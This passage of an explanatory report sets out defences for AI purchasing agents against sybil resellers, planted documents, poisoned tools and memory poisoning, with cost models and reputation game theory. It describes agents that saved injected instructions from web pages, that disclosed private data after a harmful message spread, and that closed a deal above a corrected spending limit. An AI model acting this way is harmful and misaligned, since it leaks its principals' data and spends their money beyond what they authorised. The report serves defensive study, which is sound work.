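Defences in the first row of the table mostly raise c, those in the second raise t, and those in the third lower g. In the earlier vote of eight to two, two planted texts could not change the result, so t is 2. If each text needs its own $10 web domain, the three texts needed to change the result cost about $30. A dishonest reseller that takes $38,000 for forty laptops and ships nothing can easily afford that. The company could make the fraud unprofitable by raising the cost of each text to about $12,700, by tolerating about 3,800 planted texts, or by paying only after the laptops arrive, which reduces g to almost nothing.

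Payment after delivery does not help against a manufacturer that wants the assistant to prefer its mediocre laptop. The manufacturer delivers a real product and makes a profit, and the company may never notice that it could have bought a better one. Only the defences in the first two rows of the table help in this case. The formula also does not cover attackers who want to cause damage rather than make money. It assumes that every item costs the same, although a second page is usually cheaper to write than the first.

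For tools, c is probably falling. Reid and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which found signs of AI authorship in 6 percent of MCP servers in early 2025 and 62 percent a year later.

### Limits on permissions and exposure

Limits on harm still work when the other two kinds of defence fail, so they are a sensible place to start. For agents that deal with strangers, Reid and colleagues recommend a written policy on which parties the agent may deal with, how much it may risk, what it must verify first and when it must withdraw. They also recommend hard limits on spending, tool calls and the rate of actions.

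The software has to check such limits at the moment of payment. In one of their examples, a company authorises its buying agent to spend $20,000, then realises during several days of negotiation that it meant $10,000 and corrects the figure. The agent has checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

A limit for each reseller is not enough either. If the assistant may spend $2,000 with any new reseller, twenty false ones can take $40,000. A limit of $5,000 a month on all new resellers together would cap the loss no matter how many identities the attacker created. But false resellers could use up the allowance and leave nothing for honest new ones.

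The same problem affects information. In one test by Chugh and colleagues, several students' agents each asked a professor's agent about a single weekday, so an adversary could piece together the professor's whole week. No single request looked suspicious, and the professor's agent named calendar events in every run. The purchasing assistant therefore needs a limit on what it reveals to all strangers combined, because it cannot tell which of them share an owner.

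Limits on the number of actions an agent can take protect less when the first action does the damage. The harmful message on Microsoft Research's internal platform stopped circulating only when agents reached their action limits. By then it had triggered more than 100 model calls, which the agents' owners paid for, and all six agents had disclosed private data.

Human approval can stop a first action, but Reid and colleagues warn that repeated requests tire reviewers until they approve automatically. The company could require approval only for steps it cannot undo, such as paying a new bank account, and add known bad requests to the queue to see how many its reviewers catch.

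### Who can apply each control

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers, according to the least governance any two interacting agents share. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations run their own agents under shared rules, which they agree among themselves or accept from a marketplace. In the third, agents interact with unfamiliar agents and no one governs the whole network.

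| Control | One organisation governs | Several share rules | No one governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit an agent's permissions | The organisation | Each organisation, and the rules can require it | Each organisation, for its own agents only |
| Tie agents to principals | The organisation | A shared identity system | Only for agents whose owners choose to join |
| Remove a hostile agent | The organisation | The marketplace or the members | Nobody, though each company can stop dealing with it |
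| Test the whole system | The organisation | Members, in joint tests | Nobody, so companies test against simulated attackers |
| Reverse a bad deal | The organisation | Waiting periods and a dispute process | The other party, if it cooperates, or a court |

As governance weakens, limits on harm lose the least effectiveness because the company applies them to its own agents. The company also keeps some control over influence because it runs its own votes, but it cannot count one vote per principal without knowing who the principals are. Limits on numbers lose the most effectiveness because they depend on other organisations.

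The purchasing assistant works in all three tiers. It shares notes with the company's own invoicing agent, buys through a marketplace with rules, and asks unknown agents for opinions. A company can also move to a lower tier without deciding to. If it built a service for suppliers' employees and one supplier has an agent use it instead, the company is now dealing with an agent it doesn't govern.

The tiers describe relations between agents, so they are less useful for documents. A company may govern every agent it runs and still let them search the open web, where a stranger can plant a page. For documents and tools, control of the store or registry matters more.

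### The case for restricting the network

Reid and colleagues describe two ways to operate where no one governs, and each underlies a broader position on how to defend a network. The first is to restrict the agent to a narrow task, few tools and fixed procedures. For example, a purchasing assistant would order only from approved resellers, search only listed sites and use only tools that an employee had reviewed.

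A company can do all this today without persuading anyone else to take part. Narrow permissions also limit the damage from attacks that nobody has recognised yet, and they make the system easier to approve. Conventional risk assessment starts from a list of what a system may do. Reid and colleagues report that many agents never get past the trial stage because assessors refuse to authorise behaviour they cannot characterise.

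The company may not lose much by restricting its tools, because a handful of MCP servers account for most measured installs and a short list could cover most needs. An attacker who cannot get anything onto the lists has to take over an approved supplier or alter a listed page, and an injection-only adversary can do neither.

### The case for keeping it open

The second way is to deal with strangers but build shared systems for identity, reputation and revocation, which companies join voluntarily. Its supporters can argue that approved lists go out of date, that every company repeats the same checks, and that a good new reseller may never get onto enough lists to survive. Using approved lists also protects companies less than it seems to, because approved suppliers' agents read the open web and can pass on what they find.

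Shared systems can also deter cheating in a way that no company can alone. If a reseller cheats one buyer and every other buyer learns of it, the reseller risks its whole business instead of one account. Reid and colleagues add that such systems are cheaper to build now than after large numbers of agents are already working in other ways. They use the example of Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates for secure websites automatically and for free, and which became almost universal.

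Chugh and colleagues propose a "social harness", five layers of software that manage an agent's dealings with others. The first layer gives every agent a verifiable identity tied to a known principal, and the second delivers group messages reliably and in order. The third is a personal firewall, which checks whether a sender has the authority to say what it says. The fourth sets rules for each kind of task, such as how many people must agree to a meeting. In the fifth, institutions investigate signed records of conversations and can revoke an agent's access. Such a firewall could have stopped the false claim about a cancelled appointment described earlier, if it had a record of who was entitled to cancel it. The design is still a proposal, and Chugh and colleagues don't yet know how much it would slow agents down.

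The positions overlap because an open network still needs to limit permissions and a restricted one still needs to identify its members. They differ on how much strangers contribute, whether companies can trust whoever issues identities, and whether anyone can keep reputations accurate.

### How much strangers contribute

Suppose an approved reseller charges $40,000 for forty laptops and an unknown one offers them for $38,000, payable in advance. The company saves $2,000 if the stranger is honest and loses $38,000 if not. The two balance when

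2,000(1 − p) = 38,000p,

where p is the chance of fraud. That gives p = 5 percent, so the company should refuse if it thinks fraud is any likelier. If it pays on delivery and a fraud costs it only $1,000 in delays, the balance moves to 67 percent. Limits on harm therefore make it much cheaper to be open, and a company that has them can accept strangers whom another company would be right to turn away.

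The value of dealing with strangers also depends on what the agent is buying. Many approved resellers sell ordinary laptops, but a stranger may be the only seller of a discontinued part. We have little direct evidence of how much agents gain from unknown sources in general. The earlier test of a model with and without search results did not compare established sites with unknown ones.

### What honest newcomers pay

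Restricting entry keeps out many honest newcomers, but an open network has drawbacks for them too. Friedman and Resnick (2001) proved in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that when people can change names freely, a community has to treat newcomers badly or accept less cooperation.

In their game, a large group of players meets in random pairs each round. Two players who cooperate get 1 each, and two who defect get 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a share α of the players. Everyone can see what each name has done, but any player can freely take a new name and pass for a newcomer.

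If names were permanent, players could punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and everyone would cooperate for an average payoff of 1. When new names are free, a player who cheats can return under another one. The players could threaten to stop cooperating after a single defection, but then one malicious player or one honest mistake would end cooperation for the whole group.

The alternative is for newcomers to pay dues. When an established player meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the established player defects with probability q. Cheating gains a player 1. In the next round, if the player is still in the game, returning under a new name costs 2q in a meeting with an established player. It costs q in a meeting with a newcomer, because an established name would have collected dues there. To deter cheating, the expected loss has to equal the gain:

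1 = (1 − α)·q·[2(1 − α) + α] = (1 − α)(2 − α)q.

Established players meet newcomers in α(1 − α) of cases, and each defection lowers the total payoff by 1. The average payoff is therefore

1 − α(1 − α)q = 1 − α/(2 − α).

If a tenth of the players leave each round, q is about 0.58 and the average payoff is about 0.95. The 5 percent loss falls mainly on newcomers, whose expected payoff in their first round drops from 1 to about −0.05. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better when the group is large, mistakes are rare but do happen, and α is below 0.3.

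An entry fee can replace the dues, but it excludes people for whom the money matters more. In one example, poor players value money 100 times as highly as rich ones. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the fee must be about 111 to deter the rich, but a poor player expects to gain only about 10 from the game.

### Whether the result holds for agents

Operators can create and discard agents quickly, so α, the share of players who leave each round, may be high. When α is 0.25, the loss is about 14 percent. By the same calculation, if α were above about 0.38, even defecting against every newcomer would not deter cheating, though the proofs don't cover values that high.

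The game also assumes that each player uses one name at a time and meets others at random. A principal with twenty agents can have them trade with one another until they all look established, so the dues go to its own agents. It can also replace any agent that cheats with another. These extra options make cooperation harder to sustain. The formula is therefore probably an upper limit for agent networks as well, but the dues that reach that limit would work only if the network also restricted false identities.

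The purchasing assistant can still charge dues by making new resellers ship before it pays. Friedman and Resnick describe a similar custom among people who traded playing cards online, where the trader without a reputation sent a card first. They found that dues that benefit the established party waste less than a slow start with small trades. But small first orders also limit what the company loses if its other checks fail, a benefit the game leaves out.

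### Trust in whoever issues identities

Friedman and Resnick's own remedy resembles a personhood credential. An intermediary certifies at most one name per person in each community. The person submits the name in a form the intermediary can sign but not read, much as signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper leaves a signature on the letter inside. The intermediary knows that the person has a name but not which one. In Friedman and Resnick's game, this restores full cooperation without dues or fees.

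The method protects the holder's privacy, but everyone else must trust the intermediary not to issue extra names. If it sold a thousand extra names, every rule that counts one vote per principal would fail. Friedman and Resnick suggested regular audits and auctioning the right to be the only issuer, since competing issuers would have to share their records to prevent duplicates.

According to Reid and colleagues, no widely trusted issuer of credentials for agents exists yet. A commercial platform can identify its own agents but has little reason to identify anyone else's. Issuers also can't reliably tell everyone who might check a credential that it has been revoked. Current systems therefore make credentials expire quickly, which suits short tasks better than agents that run for months. For now, these problems favour restriction for large orders, but a public body could change that because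 the main obstacles are funding and coordination.

### Whether reputation can stay honest

Friedman and Resnick assumed that the public record of past behaviour is true and set false reports aside as a separate problem. They did note that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback, apparently because users feared getting it in return.

Reid and colleagues cite research in which language models gave too much weight to praise when combining reports about other agents. They know of no reputation system in use that both corrects this bias and resists sybils.

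Verified identities would not be enough. During the false accusation on Microsoft Research's platform, one agent wrote 108 comments, more than a third of the total. Counting each agent once would have removed that agent's extra influence, but dozens of agents would still have appeared to take part. Ratings based on real payments, such as Anduin's, are harder to fake, but they cover only sellers that other known buyers have paid.

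Even an accurate reputation can fail to deter cheating. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models reputation as capital that attracts business. A longer and better record brings an agent more work, which gives it more to lose by cheating but also more to steal. The agent compares its future income with what it can steal now, minus the cost of starting again.

Suppose a reseller makes $500 a month in profit from the company and would need six months to build a new reputation. Cheating would cost it about $3,000, so the company should not pay it much more than that in advance, however good its reviews. Reputation is therefore more reliable protection against small risks than large ones. A deposit would allow larger payments, but Gatta and colleagues point out that it also raises the cost of operating honestly.

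### When one entry point undoes protection at another

A company that protects each entry point separately can miss text that moves between them. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes how corrupted tool output can end up in an agent's long-term memory during normal use. In one earlier attack it discusses, malicious web pages led search agents to save instructions that later changed their behaviour. But that study and similar ones tested agents the researchers built, so they provide little evidence of how often this would happen with leading products.

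*Utility Under Attack* (2026) and the MPBench paper both report that existing defences against prompt injection fail to cover memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets text saved to an agent's memory. MPBench is a benchmark with six classes of attack and four routes into memory. A saved claim may also have no effect until it is retrieved for a different task.

*MemPoison* (2026), another benchmark, includes planted memories that come from users, tools and other agents. It tests some defences when the agent writes to memory and others when the agent retrieves from memory. A defence at the writing stage can check where a claim came from, but not which later question it will affect. A defence at the retrieval stage can only change what the agent has already retrieved. The purchasing assistant would therefore need provenance records that stay with a claim from writing to retrieval.

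Some defences cover several entry points, but researchers have mostly tested them on one at a time. *ToolFence* (2026) uses separate benchmarks for planted content, poisoned tools, poisoned memory and long attacks to evaluate a system that checks each action before an agent carries it out. Good results on all four would not show what happens when an attacker combines a fake tool with a planted page that recommends it. The earlier experiment by Yu, Wang and colleagues combined a hostile agent's messages with planted articles, but not with fake tools.

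No test found so far lets one attacker divide a budget among false agents, planted documents and fake tools against a system that defends all three entry points. Separate results are a poor substitute. Suppose each entry point stops 90 percent of attacks, independently of the others. If an attacker tries all three and needs only one to work, the chance of success is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 percent.

If the same attack had to get past three such defences in a row, its chance of success would be 0.1 percent. Filters on agents, documents and tools work side by side, as in the first case, so an attacker needs to get past only one of them. A check just before payment comes after all three filters, so it can stop a fraudulent order whichever way the attacker got in.
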